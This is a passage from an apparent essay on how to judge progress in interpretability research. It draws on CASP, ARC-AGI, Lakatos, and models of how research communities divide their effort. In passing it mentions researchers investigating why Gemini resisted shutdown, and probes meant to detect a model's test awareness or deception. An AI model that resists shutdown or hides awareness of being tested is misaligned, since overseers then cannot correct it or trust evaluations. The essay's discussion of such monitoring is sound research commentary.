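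John Moult and others responded in 1994 with CASP, a contest held every two years. Organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have found, or soon will, but haven't published. Teams receive only the sequences, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing which team made which. The first round was sobering, and predictions for the hardest proteins were essentially random. Progress largely stalled for more than a decade from the early 2000s, and some in the field wondered whether they would ever solve the problem.

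Since the third round, CASP has used a score called GDT-TS. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and calculate

GDT-TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) ÷ 4

where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 70% within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 89.5. A score of about 20 is close to random, and about 50 means that the overall arrangement is right.

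In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next best predictions scored below 60. One assessor said that the team, then anonymous, was either close to solving the problem or had cheated. Lupas's group had tried for almost a decade to work out one protein's structure from its X-ray data without success, so nobody could have copied the answer. The group solved it readily when they started from AlphaFold2's prediction.

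CASP's organisers announced in *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020) that the problem was "largely solved for single proteins". They said that about two thirds of the predictions were comparable to experimental results, and that the next challenge was protein complexes, in which several proteins join together.

That claim has largely held. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* that the best prediction for every target in the 2024 round had the correct overall fold, although some targets were difficult for most teams. But *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* warns that this success mostly concerns proteins with at least distant relatives of known structure, and that fine details can still be wrong.

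How a protein folds is a separate question from what shape it ends up in, although people often call both "the protein folding problem". DeepMind's 2020 announcement, *AlphaFold*, used that name and quoted Moult on the puzzle of "how do proteins fold up". AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's final shape but not the steps by which the chain reaches it. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* reported that researchers still couldn't accurately predict those steps, which matter for diseases such as Alzheimer's, and *FoldPAthreader* describes a later method for predicting them. Lupas and colleagues dismiss as semantics the objection that a solution should bring understanding, but they agree that AlphaFold2 left the question of how proteins fold unanswered.

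### What made the protein claim sound?

Protein prediction is an unusually good comparison because the same field made both unsound and sound claims about the same goal. The main difference was that by 2020 researchers were using a target and a test they had set long before anyone succeeded, and the competitors couldn't see the answers. The organisers then claimed success only for the kind of protein they had tested.

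The field had not fixed an exact score that would count as "solved". According to DeepMind, Moult regarded a score of around 90 as "informally" competitive with experiment. Lupas and colleagues' rough guide puts experimental models above 95, though they also describe 92.4 as within the experimental range. A strict reader could therefore have disputed the word "solved", but only over a few points on a known scale, and AlphaFold2's lead didn't depend on which threshold was used.

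The same kind of test has since shown that some people were premature in claiming that deep learning had also solved the structures of nucleic acids such as RNA. CASP (2026) reports that in blind tests these methods were usually no better than older ones, and that both failed badly without related structures to draw on. The contest now concentrates on such weak areas. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places at the contest's latest conference, including one for immune complexes. First places only rank teams against each other, so accuracy scores are needed to tell whether any team did well.

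Blind testing works for proteins because an experiment eventually supplies the right answer. Some claims about interpretability can be tested in a similar way. If someone says that a probe detects harmful requests, others can collect new requests and count the mistakes. A claim to have explained how a model works is harder to test, because no separate experiment reveals the true explanation. When Anthropic said in 2023 that the next main obstacle was engineering rather than science, it didn't say what result would show that this was wrong. Researchers can still test the predictions that an explanation makes, but a wrong explanation can also make correct predictions, so they would have to choose ones that a wrong explanation would be likely to fail.

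## Does changing the standard of success distort judgement?

CASP's organisers could show that AlphaFold2 had succeeded because they had scored predictions in the same way for about two decades. Interpretability researchers have no scale like that, and since 2020 supporters and critics have both revised what they would count as success. People often call this goalpost-moving, which means changing the standard after the results are known. The term is usually an accusation, but a team that discovers its measure was bad ought to change it, and it is hard to tell that kind of correction from an attempt to excuse a poor result.

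### Four ways to change a standard

Suppose a team promises that a probe will flag at least 95% of the texts that a model recognises as tests, so that safety auditors know when to distrust a good result. After seeing the probe's score, supporters and critics can each lower the standard, raise it, replace the goal, or keep the goal and change how they measure it.

| Change | A supporter, after the probe flags 80% | A critic, after the probe flags 96% |
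|---|---|---|
| Lower the standard | Calls 80% good enough | Accepts 80% from a rival method that ignores the model's internals |
| Raise the standard | Demands 99% from rival methods | Demands 99% from the probe |
| Replace the goal | Values the probe for what it taught us about how models represent tests | Objects that the probe doesn't explain how the model recognises a test |
| Change the measure | Counts only texts that the model recognised confidently | Counts only the most misleading texts |

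Some of these responses could be right. If auditors mostly worry about models that hide their awareness, the misleading texts are the right ones to count. But everyone listed in the table already knew which standard would give the answer they wanted, so each change needs a reason that would have been convincing before the result was known.

A change of measure is the easiest change to miss because the goal is still called the same thing. For example, Nick Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" do one main job, but counting whole neurons could have given a figure nearer 80%.

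### When solved tasks stop counting

Critics of AI have often raised the standard. The historian Pamela McCorduck described how a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a pattern now called the AI effect. Chess had been a famous test of thinking for decades, but after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said the machine had relied on brute force and understood nothing. Reading printed text and recognising speech also came to look like ordinary engineering once machines could do them.

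The critics had a point about Deep Blue. People had valued chess as a test because they assumed that a machine that played it well could also do many other things, and Deep Blue couldn't. Deep Blue showed that chess was a poor proxy for general ability. The AI effect distorts judgement when people discard each test after a machine passes it and never say which test would count instead, because then no result can change their minds.

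### Replacing a test in the open

ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, is a better example of how to retire a test. In the first version, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Chollet built it to resist the memorisation that had helped AI reach superhuman performance on other tasks. The second version, from March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning, so people took about 300 seconds per task on average instead of 30. The third, from March 2026, puts the test-taker in an interactive environment without explaining the rules or the goal.

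The first version remained hard for AI until 2024, but scores on the later ones rose quickly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March, lists best scores of 96% on the first version and 84.6% on the second, but only 13% on the third, recorded before that version's release. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% on the third version. The annual competition limits how much computation entrants can use, and its 2025 winner scored 24.03% on the second version. The next year's winner scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

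ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, announced the third version before releasing it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report, listed the abilities the new test would require, such as exploration, planning and memory, and called it the first major format change since 2019. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* still covers all three versions, so good results on the older tests are still recognised.

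The stated purpose, to find tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", also stayed the same. Because the designers look for tasks that current AI fails, a low score when a new version launches mostly shows that they found some. How fast the score then rises is better evidence.

Even with an open test, people can choose the measure that suits their view. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the same GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the third version with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize published both results. A supporter who quoted only the higher score, or a critic who quoted only the lower one, would be changing the measure without saying so. "Human level" is also ambiguous. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, about 75% of individual participants solve any given task in the second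 version, though people can together solve every task. A model that scores 84.6% therefore beats a typical person but falls short of a group.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of the AI industry's claims, called Astra's result "great and impressive" but denied that it proved artificial general intelligence (AGI). He was partly answering OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who had described the model as AGI. This isn't a clear case of the AI effect, because the test's designers hadn't said that a high score would prove a model was AGI. They had presented the test as pointing towards AGI and showing what was still missing. Marcus also predicted that the model would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Others can check this prediction, although a determined critic will always be able to find some problems.

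### Lakatos on progress and excuses

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos addressed a similar difficulty with theories. Scientists rarely abandon a theory when a prediction fails, and Lakatos thought they were often right not to. For nearly three centuries after Copernicus put the sun at the centre, nobody could detect the small shifts in the stars' apparent positions that his theory implied. Astronomers kept the theory anyway, and in 1838 they detected the shifts with better instruments.

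The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that Lakatos judged research programmes, which are series of theories that share a hard core of central claims. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change the assumptions around it. The programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true. It is degenerating if the changes lead to no new predictions, or only to ones that fail. Newton's programme let Edmond Halley predict a comet's return decades ahead. Marxists, in Lakatos's view, made bold predictions that failed and explained each failure afterwards.

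Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, also describes a change that removes a contradiction only by making the theory claim less. Lakatos's work on geometry has a good example. Euler's formula relates the corners, edges and faces of a solid:

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2

For a cube, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. A defender of the formula could say that the hollow cube, like every other counterexample, isn't a proper polyhedron, but then the claim is only that the formula works for the solids it works for. Someone who instead asks why the hollow breaks the formula may find a more general one.

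A programme can also degenerate while its members are solving problems. Lakatos accused the philosopher Rudolf Carnap of this. Carnap had set out to show how evidence supports scientific theories, and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Solving these sub-problems felt like progress but took Carnap further from the original question. Lakatos did not object to changing the problem if the new one was more important.

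Lakatos was writing about theories, but three questions carry the idea over to standards of success:

- Did the people who changed the standard announce the change and admit what had failed?
- Does the new standard serve the original purpose, or a better one that they state openly?
- Could the work still fail the new standard? (If a critic changed it, could the work still pass?)

A bad answer is a reason to distrust a claim of progress, but it doesn't show that the programme is finished. In 1974 Peter Urbach, a student of Lakatos's ideas, argued with Lakatos's encouragement that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. In 1987 researchers found large gains in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity couldn't explain, and the environmental programme advanced.

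Lakatos allowed for such comebacks and asked only that people in a degenerating programme admit its failures. Paul Feyerabend, his friend and main opponent, objected that if funders use the criterion to decide when to stop, they will end programmes that would have recovered, and if it guides no decisions, it is hardly a criterion at all. This is a strong objection to using the criterion as a funding rule, but it matters less for judging how much to believe a progress report.

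### From full explanation to proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's team was open about replacing its goal of complete reverse-engineering with proxy tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* has a section headed "Aren't You Just Giving Up?", and it says that in a strictly technical sense the team is. A long-time critic of mechanistic interpretability commented that "most people pivot quietly" and thanked Neel Nanda for writing the post.

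The new standard suits the team's original purpose fairly well. The researchers had always hoped that understanding networks would help make advanced AI safe, although in practice they mostly pursued understanding itself. The new standard is a worse fit for someone who wants to know how networks compute.

Individual projects can fail this standard. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and tells researchers to move on if they can't find a proxy task that confirms an insight. But it also lets them choose the task after they have had the insight, so a method can look good by chance. Suppose a worthless method has a one-in-ten chance of looking good on any given task. If a researcher tries it on ten unrelated tasks, the chance that it looks good on at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

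Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar proposed that a known fact can support a theory if nobody devised the theory to explain it. One of DeepMind's own examples, the SAE features for people and places that a model recognises, meets this condition. The researchers chose their test afterwards, but they had searched for the features without considering whether the model refused to answer, so they hadn't selected the features for their effect on its answers.

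Failure is much harder to define for the approach as a whole. The team used to study models' internals in order to understand them, and now accepts work that either uses internals or aims at understanding. By its own definitions, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 used internals but wasn't interpretability, because the purpose was control. Investigating why Gemini resisted shutdown was interpretability, though the researchers only read the model's reasoning and changed the prompt. This breadth is sensible for a team that wants to be useful. But when a better prompt solves the problem, the team's success slightly weakens the case for looking inside models. Anyone estimating how tractable interpretability is should count successes that didn't use internals separately.

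### When every method scores zero

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao keeps the goal of full understanding but accepts easier measures of it, because every existing technique scores zero on the strictest ones. This lowers the standard, but for a good reason, since researchers can't use a measure to compare techniques that all score zero on it.

The weaker measures serve the original purpose only if researchers keep making them stricter, and Gao admits that researchers have little incentive to do so. A circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than one from years before. Gao wants the field to value rigour more, which would help. A more dependable remedy might be to apply each new test to older circuits. If the 2022 circuit failed a test that a newer one passed, readers could see the improvement.

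Particular circuits can fail Gao's tests, but Gao doesn't give a score or a date that would show that full understanding is out of reach. His comparison with the 2022 circuit also uses specially built models. He guesses that the technique will extend to existing models, but that could turn out to be wrong, so switching to specially built models doesn't protect the agenda from failure.

### Losing to a simple baseline

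In 2023 Anthropic's researchers judged SAE features mainly by whether people found them easier to interpret than neurons. By 2025 people were asking whether SAEs could beat linear probes. Many of the people asking worked on SAEs themselves, though it may look as though critics raised the standard after SAEs had met the old one. DeepMind's team had also expected SAEs to win, so it was testing its own prediction.

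The demand is appropriate for building safety tools. It is less appropriate for understanding models, since an SAE could reveal which concepts a model uses and still be worse at detecting a concept that researchers had already named. SAEs could also have met the demand. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites a study in which they seemed better than the alternative at detecting personal information, though they did worse on English text.

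Probes read a model's activations, as SAEs do, and they began as interpretability tools. When an SAE does worse than a probe, one way of looking inside the model has done better than another. Critics sometimes treat this as a failure of interpretability in general, which repeats the AI effect, because they no longer count probes as interpretability now that probes work.

Potts describes sceptics who hold that interpretability is only analysis, so any improvement researchers make to a model with it belongs to another field. Potts replies that this defines the field too narrowly. Supporters can also define it too broadly, as one of Potts's own examples nearly does. Potts is more definite about safety, writing that he would have been convinced if interpretability had played a meaningful role in fixing GPT-4o's sycophancy.

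After the poor results with probes, SAE supporters narrowed their claim to say that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody was looking for. This resembles excluding the hollow cube, but the narrower claim can still be tested. It implies that SAEs will beat simple methods at discovery, and Kantamneni and colleagues have already found cases in which simple methods did about as well.

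### What does "ambitious" still mean?

The first commenter under Gao's post asks what ambitious interpretability is supposed to achieve, and considers several answers. One is that a person could understand a model well enough to answer any question about it. The commenter thinks this is impossible because models contain too much detail. A weaker goal is that a person could answer any single question given enough time, but that still means checking that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model would change the answer.

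The weakest answer is that people could give explanations that fall short of proof but are much more reliable than anything from the pragmatic approach. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this. Experiments on models have turned out to be misleading, partly because when some components are disabled, others compensate, and partly because of "negative heads", attention heads that work against the answer the rest of the model favours. The commenter adds that if supporters have lowered their goal this far, it is unclear why they still call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

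Nobody in the discussion answers this directly. A later commenter comes closest, arguing that ambitious work should stay useful for longer because deep understanding may be harder for a model to evade. But that is a practical benefit, so a pragmatic researcher could want it too.

A better reply is that the two groups would still disagree about particular results, so even the weakened form of the ambitious goal leads to different research. If a probe caught 99.9% of deception and nobody knew why it worked, a pragmatic researcher would think the work was nearly finished, but an ambitious one would think it had hardly begun. Gao would regard a fully interpretable version of GPT-1 as a major achievement, whereas DeepMind's team thinks models of about that size are too unlike current ones to be a good place to explore, and expects projects on them to meet a higher standard.

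The comment is more damaging to the way people argue for ambitious work. Gao writes that it is "hard to beat the payoff" of fully understanding networks, but someone who retreats to a weaker goal because it is easier can't still claim that payoff. In the invented example used earlier to explain the funders' formula, the optimist's figures for a full account gave 10 × 0.10 × 2 = 2 units of good per extra researcher. If the optimist keeps the importance of the full account but uses the tractability of monitoring tools, the result is 10 × 0.50 × 2 = 10. This estimate is five times as high, but nobody is pursuing a goal that has both that importance and that tractability.

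Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether researchers might find a separate explanation for each kind of text but never one that holds for the whole model. Gao's post doesn't settle whether such a collection would count as full understanding. It would be better to decide that before anyone produces one.

### Learning or self-protection?

Researchers can't always choose the right measure at the start, because choosing it requires some of the understanding they are trying to gain. Mathematicians, for example, made the idea of a polyhedron precise partly by arguing about awkward solids. DeepMind's team judged SAEs by reconstruction error for too long and, like Carnap with the coloured balls, was solving a problem that its own method had created.

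The people who revise a standard are often the ones who would look bad under the old one. Even if each revision is reasonable, the result may be that no one ever has to admit the research agenda failed. Outsiders have trouble objecting because they would have to show that a series of sensible decisions were together a way of avoiding that admission.

The changes in how researchers measured success between 2020 and 2025 probably distorted judgement more than the public changes of goal did. Each paper explained its own measure, often with warnings, but the field didn't score older methods on the newer measures, so readers could easily mistake the numbers for steady progress towards full understanding. The public changes of goal, such as DeepMind's pivot and Gao's weaker tests, were easy to see and dispute.

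One way to check for distortion is to ask whether people would have changed the standard if the results had gone the other way. DeepMind's team had explained in advance why SAEs should win the harmful-requests test, so it could hardly have dismissed the test as unfair if SAEs had won. Where nobody recorded such an explanation beforehand, someone can score the old and new results under both standards. If the new method looks better only under the new standard, its supporters must defend that standard before claiming an improvement.

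## How do wrong expectations misdirect researchers and money?

A research community can recover from a misleading result that makes a method look worse than it is, but only if somebody keeps using the method. If everyone moves to something else, nobody produces the evidence that would change their minds. Researchers who are too optimistic about a method do keep producing evidence, but they could have been doing something more useful.

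### How a better method disappears

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman models how a community can abandon a good method. In the model, medical researchers choose between an old treatment and a new one. They already know how well the old treatment works, and they learn nothing about the new one by using the old one again. Each researcher uses whichever treatment looks better, then revises that judgment based on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.

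Suppose four researchers think the new treatment has a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better. Only the last two try it. The treatment really is better, but both get a mildly discouraging result, which happens 40% of the time when the treatment is better and 60% of the time when it is worse. The chance of both getting such a result is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. After all four hear about both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate has fallen to 46%, and nobody tries the treatment again. If the optimist had known only about their own result, their estimate would have been about 56%, and they would have run another experiment.

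A fixed rule makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Let the old method succeed 50% of the time and the new one 60%, although nobody knows the second figure. A team tries the new method ten times and drops it if it succeeds fewer than five times. The chance of this is

P(fewer than 5 successes) = Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(10−*k*), for *k* from 0 to 4, ≈ 0.166

so about one team in six drops the better method. From then on it collects results only from the old method, and these can't reveal the mistake. The table extends the rule to other numbers of trials, with a team always dropping the method if it succeeds less than half the time.

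| Who tests the new method | Chance that everyone drops it |
|---|---|
| One team, 10 trials | 16.6% |
| One team, 20 trials | 12.8% |
| One team, 50 trials | 5.7% |
| One team, 100 trials | 1.7% |
| Two teams, 10 trials each, deciding separately | 2.8% |
| Three teams, 10 trials each, deciding separately | 0.5% |
| Three teams pooling 30 trials for one decision | 9.7% |

Three teams that decide separately do far better than three teams that pool the same 30 trials, because only one team has to persist for evidence to keep accumulating. But separate decisions also make it more likely that some team will keep a bad method. If the new method succeeded only 40% of the time, a single team would have a 37% chance of keeping it after ten trials, and the chance that at least one of three teams would keep it is 75%. Keeping a bad method is easier to correct than dropping a good one, since the team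 that keeps it goes on testing it. The figures for separate teams assume that their errors are unrelated, which wouldn't be true if they had all used the same flawed test.

### Should scientists talk to each other less?

In Zollman's computer simulations of such communities, those where each researcher heard only from two neighbours in a circle settled on the better method more often than those where everyone heard everything, though they took longer. In a fully connected community, a run of unlucky results reaches everyone at once.

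*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) showed that this result depends heavily on the methods' success rates and the size of the community. Zollman had given the new method a success rate of 50.1%, against 50% for the old one. With six researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, the circle's advantage shrank to about two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and effectively vanished at 53%. It also shrank in larger communities. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected community was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the circle was always right but took 1,977 rounds.

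So "talk less" is poor general advice. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend running more trials, adding people, or having researchers test a method to learn about it even when they think it is probably worse. But they also accept that some temporary disagreement about which method is best helps a community avoid dropping good ideas. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, similarly holds that variety in what people try is valuable for hard problems, matters little for easy ones, and usually delays agreement. Several laboratory experiments have also found that limiting information can improve a human group's search.

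Interpretability is probably towards the hard end, because researchers have few clear trials and often disagree about whether one succeeded. The model fits less well in other respects. Unlike a slot machine with a fixed payout, a research method improves as people work on it, so leaving early also loses those improvements. But people who prefer probes often run an SAE for comparison, so evidence about SAEs keeps arriving after most of their supporters have left.

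### What happened with stomach ulcers?

Philosophers usually illustrate Zollman's model with the history of peptic ulcers. Doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria might cause ulcers, but a rival theory blamed stomach acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in the stomach lining in samples from 1,180 people, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. For about three decades, most researchers concentrated on controlling acid. Then Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that causes most ulcers. Partly out of frustration that so few people believed them, Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and fell ill. He and Warren won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005.

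Almost no researchers were working on the theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers when Palmer's influential negative study appeared. The study could therefore hardly have persuaded them to abandon this correct theory, although that is how the story is usually told. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four of 162 papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 contained "acid" or a word that includes it.

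Radomski and colleagues suggest several earlier reasons for the decline. Researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others couldn't reproduce their results. Cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion seemed to work as a treatment. Ulcers became common among soldiers during the Second World War, which made stress seem a plausible cause. The search covered only English-language journals, and the database's labels may have missed some papers, but the count of four out of 162 could be off by a lot without changing the conclusion.

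The corrected history is a poor example of too much communication, but it still illustrates what happens once people stop looking. In 1940 two researchers had warned that the kind of stain Palmer later used was unsuitable, and Palmer cited their paper. A field with active bacterial researchers would probably have noticed the problem. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with success, but he couldn't get the results published, and the Greek authorities eventually fined him.

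### Why put anyone on the worse method?

The examples so far concern people who are mistaken about which method is better. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) argues that a community should often split its effort even when everyone correctly agrees on which method is better. In its example, chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, which give each chemist the better chance of success, or guess and build toy models. Being rational, they all choose the X-rays, and they still haven't solved the problem.

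A second person on a method usually adds less than the first did. Kitcher writes the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people as

*P*(*n*) = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *p* is the chance with unlimited staff and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. If at most one of the two methods can work, the best number of people to put on the more promising method, out of *N* in total, is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) ÷ 2*k*

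With 100 researchers, *k* = 0.05, and long-run chances of 60% and 30%, the formula assigns 57 people to the better method and 43 to the worse one. This split gives a combined 83% chance of success, compared with 60% if all 100 work on the better method. The gain is smaller if both methods could work. If their chances were independent, the same split would give 68%.

With only ten researchers and the same values of *k*, *p*₁ and *p*₂, all ten should use the better method instead of splitting up, because there is still plenty of useful work to do with it. The case for using several methods is therefore stronger in a field with hundreds of people than in one with a dozen.

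Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations showed that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks the community was better off because they did, whether or not du Toit's own choice was reasonable.

*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Michael Strevens, 2003) describes one way a community could get people to work on the less promising method. In science, nearly all the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. A newcomer has little chance of being first with a crowded method, so a weaker method with few people working on it can be the better career move. Strevens argues that this reward system distributes effort in a way that benefits society.

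Kitcher's and Strevens's models assume, roughly, that researchers know how many people are working on each project and how each project's chances depend on that number. Michael Weisberg's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes work with Ryan Muldoon showing that slightly weaker versions of these two assumptions change how the models behave. Interpretability researchers know neither thing very well. Credit may also work less smoothly in interpretability than Strevens's account requires, because people can disagree for years about whether anyone has made the discovery. These objections undermine the exact split between approaches that the models recommend, but not the basic argument for backing more than one.

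### How much of AI safety is interpretability?

A critic who says that too many people work on interpretability needs to know how many do. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent people were doing technical AI safety research, and 500 more were doing non-technical work such as policy. The technical workforce was growing by about 21% a year, which would bring it to a little over 700 by the end of 2026. Interpretability was one of the three largest technical categories, but another was a miscellaneous category, so the ranking depends a good deal on how one groups the organisations.

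*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on pragmatic interpretability. Dividing that by 600 gives 5–10%, but the two sources may not count the same people, and the figure excludes ambitious interpretability. The review lists Dario Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers under this branch, which suggests a fairly loose boundary. Estimates of 10% and 25% for interpretability's total share are both defensible. Neither source covers Anthropic's move towards present safety work over the following year.

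Money is harder to count, because AI companies employ many of these researchers and don't publish what each team costs. At an assumed $300,000 per person, 30 to 60 people cost $9 million to $18 million a year, excluding computing. The $150 million that the start-up Goodfire raised would pay for that workforce for 8 to 17 years. But investors who hope to sell interpretability tools probably wouldn't otherwise have given the money to safety research, so other safety work didn't necessarily lose an equal amount.

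### What did experts want funded?

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) asked experts which research on AI reliability and security deserved investment. According to the abstract, 53 experts rated the importance and tractability of 105 research areas. The researchers multiplied the two scores to get each area's "promise", which could be at most 25.

The experts favoured practical evaluation and monitoring over theory. Forecasting what AI systems will be able to do ranked first, and six of the ten most promising areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities. Research on how several AI systems interact also ranked consistently high. *Expert Survey* also lists eight areas that the experts considered highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years.

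The budget and time limit behind a tractability score matter a lot for a long-term agenda. Suppose an area scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, which multiply to a promise of 10. It would rank below a less important area that scores 3 and 4, for a promise of 12. If the first area needed eight years to show results, its low tractability score would be accurate for a funder with a two-year grant, but it would be little evidence of whether the work could eventually succeed. Reporting the score as "experts think this is intractable" would leave out the time limit.

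Unlike the formula funders usually use, the promise score also leaves out neglectedness, so an area with 200 people can have the same score as an area with two. The survey is useful for finding out what specialists think is worth doing soon, but it can't show by itself whether an area already has too many people.

### Easy to enter and pleasant to do

In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, argued that interpretability was taking too large a share of the safety community's effort, especially among newcomers. Segerie doubted most of the ways it was supposed to reduce danger, and wanted more work on coordination, governance and preventing dangerous systems from being built. Segerie also worried that heavy investment in interpretability might encourage people to think that companies should build powerful, dangerous AI first and then make it safe.

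Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, complained the same year that too many interpretability papers offered an explanation that appealed to intuition, often for a small model or a hand-picked example. He thought too few produced a tool that an engineer would choose over the alternatives.

Critics say such work is popular partly because it is easy to start and enjoyable to do. A student can download a small open model, follow a free tutorial and find something new within weeks. The results are often pretty, and finding structure inside a network may be more satisfying than writing a policy memo. Fujimura's account of scientific bandwagons would predict a similar rush. But an easy start also gives people quick feedback and teaches them skills they can use elsewhere. The problem comes when people mistake the pleasure or speed of the work for evidence that it will reduce risk.

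One defender of interpretability replied to Segerie that nobody can judge basic science by listing its uses in advance. The first people to study electricity couldn't have said what it would be good for. Segerie answered, rightly, that this argument would justify almost any research. The defender then proposed a narrower test, which favors deep problems that involve surprising phenomena and allow experiments with rapid feedback. Interpretability does well on that test. For example, researchers trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Changing that representation changed the network's predictions accordingly. Several existing theories of how networks learn gave no reason to expect this.

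Even this defender agreed that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight, but participants disagreed about what should replace it. Segerie had listed alternatives without arguing for each in detail, and acknowledged this about governance work. Another participant thought that mathematical theories of deep learning were a more direct route to understanding and that far fewer people worked on them. Unlike Segerie, this participant wanted more basic science, so people who agree that interpretability is overcrowded may still want to move its researchers in opposite directions.

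Later events support both sides. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team adopted a standard similar to Casper's demand for useful tools, after regretting that it had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. But the team could change course quickly because it already had people who knew how to work with a model's activations. Barez and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to the field, list opportunity cost among its risks because they think heavy investment could delay safeguards based on behaviour. They also report that current tools for reading a model's internals, such as activation oracles, give no clear advantage to AI agents that investigate other models. That conflicts with Anthropic's encouraging results from a tool that describes activations in English, so it is still uncertain how useful this research is in practice.

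### Leaving too early or staying too long

A community can avoid dropping good methods by encouraging stubbornness, but it will then also keep bad ones. Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the mechanisms that maintain variety can also do harm by slowing agreement on a successful theory. If a simple probe is the best available way to catch dangerous requests, a company that spends two more years trying to beat it with SAEs leaves its users with a worse safeguard in the meantime.

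The danger of leaving too early is greater for ambitious interpretability. Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved away from it within about a year of each other, after reading many of the same results, so they resemble teams that pooled their trials more than the separate teams in the table. Not everyone has left. Leo Gao at OpenAI still argues for full understanding, and Cammarata's colleagues are still reading neurons. Returning would also be easier than it was for ulcer researchers, because much of the code and many of the models are public. But the field might lose experience and the improvements that a larger group would have made.

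Kitcher's argument supports keeping some people on ambitious work even if most experts think it's the worse bet, but a funder can't use it to decide between 20 people and 200. A funder who thinks powerful AI will arrive in three years should choose a smaller number than one who expects it in twenty.

Estimating the harm from a wrong expectation requires knowing what the same people would have done otherwise. Suppose a critic believes that 50 interpretability researchers should have worked on testing for dangerous capabilities. If 20 of them would never have entered AI safety without interpretability, only 30 could have moved. Those 30 might have been worse at testing, or might have joined a project that already had enough people. Some of what researchers learned from studying SAEs also went into later work on probes and steering, so not all of their time was lost.

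The same gap makes it hard to estimate how much is lost through pessimism, because nobody can list the results that ambitious interpretability would have produced with twice the staff. Other research agendas had failures too, but fewer people have reviewed them as publicly as DeepMind's team did with SAEs. Comparing interpretability's known disappointments with the successes people hoped for elsewhere therefore makes the loss from optimism about interpretability look larger than it may have been.

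## How well can experts predict which research will succeed?

When funders estimate how tractable a research agenda is, they are making a forecast. Experts predict the results of single experiments fairly well when their answers are averaged, but they have done much worse at predicting when a famous problem will be solved or how fast AI will improve.

### Single experiments

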